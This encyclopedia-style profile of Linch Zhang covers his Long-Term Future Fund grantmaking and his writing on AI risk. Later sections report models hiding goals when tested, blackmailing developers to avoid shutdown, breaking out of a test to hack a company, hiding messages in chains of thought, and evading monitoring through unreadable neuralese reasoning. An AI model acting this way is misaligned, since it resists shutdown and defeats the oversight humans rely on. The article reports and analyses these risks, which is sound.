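The argument depends on managers recognising the important cases quickly. Zhang admitted that it would fail if a grantmaker had poor judgement, but thought that spending longer on each application would not help such a person much, and that advice from senior grantmakers and careful reviews of past grants would help more. In August 2023 the fund was still working with outside investigators to set up such reviews. Zhang and Parikh called their evidence that the grants were as good as Open Philanthropy's "pretty loose".

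### The marginal grant

The marginal grant, meaning the grant a fund would make with its next dollar, is a better measure of what a donation buys than the fund's average or best project. Those projects would usually get funded without the donation, though donors often imagine that their money pays for them.

To show donors what this meant, Parikh ranked the previous six months of applications by score and worked out how far down the list different budgets would reach. He and Zhang picked applications at random from each budget level, and Zhang altered and combined them into fictional examples. Each row below shows a grant the fund would probably make only if it raised about the amount listed over six months.

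| Raised in six months | Threshold | Fictional grant |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science PhD to study new ways that advanced AI models fail |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $7,500 to help a physics PhD student move into AI safety |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $15,000 to translate a blog series about AI and the future into Spanish |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a researcher to change direction after an earlier grant produced little |
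| $10 million | Below 2.0 | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers did not think was very important |

The examples are rough, partly because they leave out most of what managers would know about the applicant. Zhang said a typical application near the bar comes from a recent graduate of a top university who wants to do independent research and shows some commitment and ability, but whose proposal the managers do not find compelling. He and Parikh told readers to give elsewhere if they thought another organisation would make better use of the next dollar. The fund published similar lists that November and, a year later, in *The grant decision boundary* (2024).

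### Adverse selection

Less than two weeks after the marginal-grant post, Zhang warned donors about a risk in choosing projects themselves. If a fairly well-known project still needs money, other funders may have already rejected it, sometimes for reasons they cannot make public. This is adverse selection, in which the projects left for a new or less informed funder are worse than average because better-informed funders have already chosen the ones they want.

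If half of 100 projects are good, and an experienced funder supports 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, it funds 40 good projects and 10 bad ones. Only 10 of the 50 projects left for the next donor are good, so a project's chance of being good has dropped from 50% to 20%, even if it looks just as promising.

*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) describes real cases in anonymised form. In one, an academic proposed what sounded like a new line of research on existential safety. None of the managers knew the field, but Zhang found a respected scientist in a neighbouring one, who told him that the idea was common there and not new as the applicant had claimed. A donor without that contact could easily have been impressed. In other cases, donors told a manager that they had paid for a project because they were confident the fund would support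 it and they could act faster than the fund. The fund had already rejected several of those projects.

Zhang also gave an example where caution was a mistake. He had minor concerns about an applicant's history, but another funder paid before he finished investigating. When he followed up later, he was reasonably sure none of his worries had come true.

Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, was by then working on Manifund, a site for funding projects. He thought longtermist grants might be more like investments in start-ups, where one huge success makes up for many failures. If one project in 100 is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 and the rest are worth nothing, funding all of them gains 600. But he accepted that if two are worth +1,000 and three are worth −1,000, funding all of them loses 1,000 and careful selection matters much more. Jeff Kaufman had pointed out that a start-up investor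 can lose only the money invested, while a bad grant might cause serious harm. The disagreement therefore depends on how bad the worst projects are, and neither had data on that.

The writer Scott Alexander asked why grantmakers did not warn one another in a private channel. Zhang said they were working on something like this, and Parikh said that the fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had been doing it semi-systematically for about a year. A commenter called Yellow objected that private warnings could be less fair to applicants than public ones, because negative opinions would spread among funders without the applicant knowing, and one person's judgement could replace several independent ones. Zhang agreed that funders should not pass on the mere fact that a proposal fell below their bar, or their opinion of public work that others could read for themselves. But he wanted them to share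 expert advice that another funder might not think to get, and concerns about an applicant's character.

### The shortage of money in 2023

The Long-Term Future Fund ran short of money in 2023, while applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The Future Fund, another large longtermist funder, had closed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Falling technology shares and cryptocurrency prices probably reduced donations too. By 3 July 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had $992,871 in reserve, about one month's spending, and it put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its funding bar.

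Open Philanthropy provided about 40–45% of the fund's money in 2022, and both organisations wanted the fund to become more independent. In *EA Funds organisational update* (calebp, 2023), Parikh announced that Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grants with a temporary match of $2 for every $1 from the public, up to $3.5 million. Bergal, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, would step down as chair.

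Zhang and Parikh asked the public for about $2.7 million over six months. The fund wanted to spend $6.2 million, including $200,000 towards running costs. It expected $700,000 in donations without a campaign, which Open Philanthropy's match would raise to $2.1 million. The remaining $4.1 million would come from another $2 million in donations and $2.1 million from Open Philanthropy, which would then reach its matching limit.

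By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million in donations and firm promises, or $3.3 million with the match. That allowed it to spend about $550,000 a month, compared with a target of $1 million. Zhang reported on 21 December that donors had used up the match. Part of the money came through his page on Manifund, which lists eight donations totaling $141,457, including one of $100,000.

He warned a donor there not to assume that the match tripled the value of a gift. Open Philanthropy's contribution came from its longtermist budget, so the money would probably have gone to similar causes anyway. If its other grants were just as good, a donor who gave $1 and drew a $2 match had added only the original $1.

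Parikh guessed that $100 in August was worth as much to the fund as $140 three months later. Tyler Maule, a prospective donor, doubted this and asked why the fund could not pay half of each grant now and the rest later. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, answered that extra money would pay for more grants rather than larger ones. He also expected many problems with delayed payments.

Another reader would have given $300,000–400,000 but feared that AI safety funding was helping to advance AI. Several managers, including Zhang, replied but could not give strong assurances that the fund's work did no net harm.

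### Delays and conflicts of interest

The most common complaint was about slow replies. The median wait from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, but some people waited much longer, and Bergal put the average across all time at 54 days. Bergal accepted a fair share of the blame and apologised to applicants. Bergal thought the underlying problem was relying on part-time managers with little formal accountability to meet a steady stream of deadlines. JJ Hepburn wrote that his experience with EA Funds was a significant part of his decision to close AI Safety Support, which he ran.

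In September 2023 Ryan Carey called the malfunction severe. The fund's website still promised a reply within eight weeks, and he had heard that applicants who waited longer might have to send several emails to find out what was happening with their applications. He suggested that if the fund could not manage the basics, donors should look elsewhere for an alternative to Open Philanthropy.

Zhang called the criticism "very fair" and said that he often felt he did not have things together at a basic level. He had taken on more hours partly because people had been talking about replacing the fund since he joined, and he increasingly doubted that anyone would. Parikh thought the criticism was unfair because he had heard similar complaints about other EA funders. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager who also runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, blamed a roughly fivefold rise in grant volume.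 Another commenter replied that the surge had lasted eight months or more, which was long enough for the fund to have adapted.

The fund then advertised for a full-time chair at $120,000–240,000 a year. The advertisement, *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* (Linch, calebp and abergal, 2023), also admitted that the managers disagreed about basic strategy, such as how far to concentrate on AI. Zhang did not put himself forward, saying he lacked the technical depth and reliability the job needed. Parikh was chair by the time of the 2024 report. In December 2025 Carey asked what had come of the search, and whether the fund had really granted only $750,000 that year.

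Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, was more worried about who got the money. Managers had little time, so they relied on personal networks and other people's impressions, and applicants they already knew about were much more likely to get funding. Kagan did not return to the fund after a break, partly because she had doubts about a system that mostly moved money within existing social circles with little supervision.

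Zhang thought conflicts of interest were unavoidable in such a small community. The fund had supported Rethink Priorities in 2021, for instance, before he joined. At first he withdrew from decisions even over small conflicts, but he found that the person with a connection often knew most about the project. He decided he would always withdraw over romantic relationships, very likely over employers and housemates, and probably over close friends. In other cases he would normally declare the connection and still take part. He also tried not to become too friendly with grantees. These rules cover conflicts in individual decisions, but they do not help good applicants unknown to the fund.

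### The closure in August 2026

In December 2024, *A qualitative case for LTFF* argued for keeping the fund going because few others supported independent safety researchers and people changing careers. Less than two years later, the managers decided to step back and close it. They believed donors had trusted them personally to choose the grants.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) explains the decision in the first person. Parikh apparently wrote it, since the author planned to advise the successor fund and EA Funds gives him that role. The author warned that other managers might disagree with parts of the explanation, which does not separately give Zhang's reasons.

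One reason was that other funders now made many grants in AI safety, and the author thought the field needed people who could notice neglected ideas and act on them more than it needed extra hours of evaluation. Full-time grantmaking left little time to develop this ability. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable. Finally, some of the grants the author liked most, such as those to individuals, companies or projects close to political advocacy, created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. The author had started to avoid applications the centre would struggle to handle.

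About $3.7 million remained. The managers set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applications and longtermist projects, and planned to distribute much of it through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that Habryka started. The other $0.9 million or so would seed the Transformative AI Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund's successor at EA Funds.

Habryka's double role created a conflict of interest. Lightcone agreed to waive its 5% fee, which would have come to $140,000 if all $2.8 million had gone through the platform. One reader welcomed the waiver but thought the larger risk was bias in who received the grants, since many applicants would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

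The new fund also makes small, early grants, typically below $150,000, but it focuses more narrowly on AI and has a full-time team under Lowe Lundin. Having a full-time team addresses Bergal's and Kagan's complaints about part-time managers, although according to the closure announcement, full-time grantmakers struggle to develop deep knowledge of the field. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports and asked people to judge the new fund by them. The pledge organisation Giving What We Can decided in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that its assessment of the old fund could not carry over to the new team, and it planned to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027.

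## The Linchpin, Forethought and the case for AI catastrophe

Zhang launched his newsletter, The Linchpin, on 2 July 2025. The first post in its archive is *Eating Honey is (Probably) Fine, Actually*, a reply to another blogger about insect welfare. Zhang reported in *Surprising but Inevitable* (Linch, 2026) that the newsletter had 1,000 subscribers and about 100,000 readers six months after its launch. By then he had written 21 posts, 15 of which he counted as "serious", on subjects including ageing, stealth aircraft and the causes of war. About a third of his views came from one post, a collection of nine intellectual jokes that he had meant to be popular.

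In November 2025 he joined Inkhaven, a writing residency in Oakland, and wrote a post every day. He expected the quality to drop, so he put these posts on a separate blog, The Inchpin, which Reletter's directory entry describes as "the more casual and lower-quality alternative" to his main blog. He still thought a few of the posts had turned out well. One was about rock paper scissors, where a player who chooses at random cannot be exploited but cannot exploit anyone else either. In tournaments, computer programs compete to find patterns in their opponents' play without revealing their own.

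### Many kinds of evidence

Zhang trusts a conclusion more when several different methods support it, which he calls consilience, than when it depends on only one, such as Bayesian reasoning. He also wants readers to notice selection effects, where the way people come to see something distorts what they see. In one of his everyday examples, a university has one lecture with 90 students and nine with 10 each. The average lecture has 18 students, but the average student sits in a lecture with 50. His 2023 warning to donors about adverse selection also described a selection effect.

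*Why Are We All Cowards?*, from 10 July 2025, combines several kinds of evidence to argue that people value staying alive far more than their ancestors did. One measure is the value of a statistical life, which economists often work out from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs. If people want $1,140 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they value a statistical life at $11.4 million. That is the current US figure, and Zhang thought it was probably about ten times the figure of a century ago, after adjusting for inflation. He also cited healthcare spending, Covid-19 lockdowns and parents who no longer let their children roam. In *The rising premium of life*, a short summary of the essay, he called this way of combining evidence the outlook of a "fox", who draws on many ideas, rather than a "hedgehog", who relies on one.

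Zhang proposed four causes:

- Richer people can buy more safety, and probably have better lives to protect.
- Each generation grows up safer than the last and so tolerates less danger.
- Fewer people are religious.
- Families have fewer children.

The Browser's *Cowards Manifesto* (2025), a selection of recommended articles, called the essay "interesting throughout".

Readers most often objected that only the first cause is needed, because people are richer and so they buy more life. Zhang answered in *The rising premium of life part 2*. He granted that this explanation was simpler than his own theory and that economists had built quantitative models of it, while he had offered only verbal explanations. But he pointed out that healthcare spending per person in wealthy countries had grown about 13.5 times since 1950, after inflation, while income had grown only about four times. He did not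 consider this decisive, since people who already have plenty of everything else may sensibly spend a growing share of income on living longer.

His better reply was about caution that costs no money, such as keeping children indoors. He wrote that rich children in 1970 had more freedom than poor children today. He guessed that income explained most of the rise in spending on health and safety, but only 10–40% of the changes in behaviour that cost no money. This does not fully answer the objection, because people who expect long and comfortable lives have more to lose from any risk, so wealth could also explain some of the caution that costs nothing.

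The objection also exposes a weakness in consilience. Several measures that agree are strong evidence only if they could easily have disagreed, and healthcare spending, safety rules and cautious parenting might all rise together as a country gets richer. Zhang had discounted his own forecasting rank in 2020 for a similar reason. In the follow-up he gave a 35% probability to the rival theory that people have become more averse to risk or loss of every kind. He also admitted that rising deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol were fairly strong evidence against a simple version of his thesis, and that he wasn't satisfied with any of his explanations for them.

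### Turning to AI

In January 2026 Zhang called AI "likely the biggest deal this century" and said he wanted to address it more seriously. He had barely addressed it in the newsletter's first six months, apart from a guide to his AI safety satire. He expected his next job to affect how much he wrote about AI, but did not know whether he would write more or less.

That job was at Forethought, whose website listed him as a visiting scholar in spring 2026 and showed no publications on his page. By the autumn, his biography in Reletter's *The Linchpin* listed Forethought as his current post and grantmaking as a past one. His main public writing on AI that year was in the newsletter.

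Zhang thought every existing argument for the danger of AI was overcomplicated, with unnecessary details and elaborate analogies, or too much attention to disputes among insiders. In a post on the EA Forum, he added that the arguments used too much jargon and often sounded like science fiction, which may once have been hard to avoid but no longer was. He planned a replacement of 1,000 to 1,200 words but wrote about 2,500. He admitted that he had not fully succeeded, partly because he naturally includes extra details when he writes.

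### The four steps

The result, *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (Linch, 2026), appeared in February. Zhang said it was plausibly the most important thing he had written for the newsletter. Its steps are:

1. The largest technology companies are building AI that will outperform people at almost every task of economic or military value.
2. Many of these systems will pursue goals in the real world.
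3. Nobody can specify what the systems will want or verify what they will do.
4. This can end very badly.

#### AI that outperforms people

Zhang began by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta AI had all said they aimed to build AI at or above human level, and that their companies were spending billions of dollars on it. He thought they would probably succeed if nobody stopped them. AI had become more general as well as more capable, and language models had gone from writing barely coherent sentences to writing college-level essays in seven years.

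He also argued that all but the most optimistic forecasters had badly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 1997, experts thought AI would need another hundred years to beat the best human players at the board game Go. In a 2022 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to write simple Python functions until 2027. By the end of 2024, AI was writing between 11% and 31% of new Python code.

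A commenter on LessWrong, where Zhang also posted the essay as *The simplest case for AI catastrophe*, questioned the survey example, saying that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot could already write simple Python functions when it came out in October 2021. Zhang replied with a link to a chart of the survey results. If the commenter was right, either the researchers had not noticed what existing tools could do, or the survey set a higher bar than Zhang's summary suggests and the example exaggerates their mistake. Zhang gave no examples of predictions that turned out too optimistic, so his list cannot show how often forecasters erred in each direction. But his claim has other support, including the similar admission by the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive.

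Zhang did not offer a date of his own. He had thought about the timing more than most people in the field, sometimes professionally, and still considered it right to be "highly confused" about whether it would take three years or thirty. The argument holds in either case, although the time available to prepare would be very different.

He was more definite about fiction, writing in *The Linchpin* in April 2026 that language models were still considerably worse than the best human authors, but that AI would inevitably overtake them, whether in one year or several. The post was a tribute to the science fiction writer Tomás Bjartur, whom Zhang called "the last prodigy" in the title.

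#### Systems that pursue goals

Zhang expected AI systems that make plans and carry them out, some of them by controlling robots and other machines. Many people who accept that AI will become very capable instead imagine a better chatbot or encyclopedia. Companies were already working on systems that act on plans. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, could complete programming projects by itself. In February, AI systems could often plan only several hours ahead and struggled to follow a plan over several days, but they were improving quickly.

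His main reason was the incentive to build such systems. A company would like expert advice on running its factory, but it would rather have an AI that runs the factory, including the logistics and hiring. An army would often prefer a drone that plans its own attack to one that waits for a slow human decision. On this argument, AI systems would have goals because buyers want them to, so the argument does not assume that goals appear by accident. But it applies best to systems that do what their owners want, and it also gives developers a reason to work on control.

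#### Goals that nobody can check

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions. To build a modern AI, developers first train a network on enormous amounts of text until it becomes very good at predicting the next word. The network is not much use yet. It may answer a request for help with taxes with an insult, because people on the internet often do. Developers then train it in many practice situations to behave like a helpful assistant. In Zhang's terms, they "grow" the system and then "shape" it, but they never write down its goals.

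He agreed that shaping works up to a point, since companies notice embarrassing behaviour and train it away. He expected it to fail later for several reasons. More capable models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and can hide goals their developers would not like. Models that pursue goals more strongly will probably also try to protect themselves and those goals. In many test situations, almost all leading models had been willing to blackmail developers to avoid a shutdown. AI that acts in the world will also keep meeting situations unlike any in its training.

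The blackmail tests are evidence that shaping can fail under laboratory conditions, but they do not show how often it fails in ordinary use. A model that behaves well may have recognised the test, so it is harder to show through testing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous.

Zhang did not rank his premises, but his argument depends most on this one. Companies are openly trying to build AI that outperforms people and acts on its own, so anyone who doubts those steps has to expect the companies to fail. If the companies also learned to control AI's goals, AI could surpass people at everything without the catastrophe Zhang describes.

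#### How it could end badly

Zhang described two ways in which AI with the wrong goals could kill most or all of humanity. It might attack first, to stop people from interfering or building a rival. Or people might die as a side effect, for instance if AI cooled the planet to run its data centres more efficiently, or if several AI systems fought one another. He compared these deaths to those of bats that were killed in the first US Gulf War without being targeted. Neither scenario requires AI to be conscious or to hate anyone.

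The weakest step in the argument is from imperfect goals to fatal ones. Zhang wrote at one point that AI would want things "different enough" from what people want, and at another that "slightly different" would suffice. His examples of side effects involve goals that leave out human wellbeing entirely, which is a large difference. Training that mostly works might leave AI with some concern for people, and a very powerful system could perhaps keep them alive with little effect on its other goals.

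One reader's comment suggests that a stronger species might care a little about a weaker one and still do it great harm. People know that pigs are intelligent, but still farm them in terrible conditions because they like bacon. The comparison is imperfect, because pigs did not train people to look after them.

Zhang did see grounds for hope. The companies' patchwork of safety measures might be good enough, regulation might prevent the worst shortcuts, and governments might agree to slow or pause AI development worldwide. He also wrote that safety research, some of which he had helped to fund as a grantmaker, could raise the chance of survival "a little on the margin".

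### Replies to the case

On the EA Forum, where the essay appeared as *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps*, one reader called it the best simple case they had read. The LessWrong comments were more critical.

One commenter there said that the simplest case was a person telling an AI agent to create a deadly virus, which would require capable AI but not AI with goals of its own. Another asked whether Zhang should mention that a few people with obedient, superhuman AI might not make life good or even tolerable for everyone else. Zhang thought most readers already distrusted technology executives with that much power. He left the subject out because the essay was long enough and because he feared that the image of a villainous chief executive would overshadow his other points. Both objections add dangers to his list, and they mean that controlling AI would not be enough to make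 it safe.

A commenter who was writing a refutation of what they called the AI-doom position found the essay substantial enough to argue against, and praised Zhang for writing that AI "can" rather than "will" end badly. Zhang replied that he had deliberately removed many of his usual expressions of uncertainty to make the essay more pleasant to read. He went further than "can" in the conclusion, where he wrote that people who share the world with far more capable beings will, by default, not get what they want. The essay gives no probability of catastrophe, which is surprising because Zhang became known for putting numbers on uncertain events. Readers who accept every step could still disagree about whether the danger is 2% or 80%, and those numbers might call for very different policies.

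In autumn 2026, Zhang discussed routes to an AI takeover in a livestream with Daniel Muñoz, a philosopher who writes the newsletter Big iff True. In his introduction to the recording, Zhang again set out the February case as his basic argument.

### Reasoning that people cannot read

Between the essay and the livestream, Zhang wrote about a practical form of the control problem. *What is neuralese?* (2026) is about whether people will still be able to read AI's reasoning. A language model can answer quickly in one pass through its network. For harder problems, it writes intermediate thoughts in ordinary language, reads them back and continues, often many times. These notes, which researchers call a chain of thought, made models better at difficult tasks. They also let a person, or a weaker but more trusted model, look for signs of bad intentions.

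Neuralese would replace the written notes with long streams of numbers, like those already passed between a model's layers. Numbers can carry much more information than words, so the model might reason more efficiently. At the time of Zhang's post, no released model was known to use neuralese, and the benefits were mostly theoretical. The drawback was clearer to him, because without readable notes people could judge a model only by its actions and might catch misbehavior only as it happened.

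He wrote the post within a day of a report by the technology publication The Information. According to leaks, OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might be a hybrid. Zhang took this to mean that Astra repeated some of its internal steps in neuralese but still needed written reasoning to think well. He called this "pretty bad", mainly because he saw it as a step towards models that reason entirely in numbers.

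He then answered three replies from OpenAI. One was that Astra takes few hidden steps before it writes something readable, so monitoring loses little. Zhang agreed that the loss of monitoring was what mattered, but said that outsiders had no direct evidence on it and that the number of hidden steps might be a setting the company could raise later. Other researchers had told him they feared that a series of changes, each reasonable by itself, would gradually remove every safeguard.

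OpenAI's second reply was that chains of thought were never a perfect or permanent safeguard, and that researchers should learn to read a model's internal activity directly. Zhang agreed with the first point. Models can leave important things out of their chains of thought, and might even hide messages in them. Readable chains of thought also help only if somebody reads them, and he thought nobody had when unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked another company, the subject of an earlier post. But he saw no sense in giving up a working safeguard before its replacement was ready, just as an employer filling a high-stakes job would not drop interviews because brain scans might one day reveal what candidates intend.

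The analogy holds, although Zhang was too pessimistic when he wrote that the scans "don't work". Anthropic had already trained tools to translate a model's internal activity into English, and by December 2026 it was using such tools in its monitoring. It still did not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence, which supports Zhang's preference for keeping both.

The last reply was that public discussion of neuralese might encourage companies to build it. Zhang granted that this was a real drawback, but argued that people at the leading companies already knew far more about neuralese than the public did, and that journalists and legislators could not respond to a risk they had never heard of. He asked journalists to investigate, and suggested that employees of companies building neuralese push for reform or quit.

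His prediction that companies would not stop at a hybrid is less certain than his case for keeping the notes readable. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* collects six arguments for expecting the change and seven against. One argument for it is that a model loses a lot of information when it has to put its thoughts into words. An argument against is that reasoning in language may already work so well that a company would need a great deal of extra training before anything else beat it. Zhang himself called the benefits of the change dubious, which gives companies less reason to do that training. He answered that technology companies are often keen to build things with large downsides and dubious benefits, and that only regulation or a revolt by employees would stop them.
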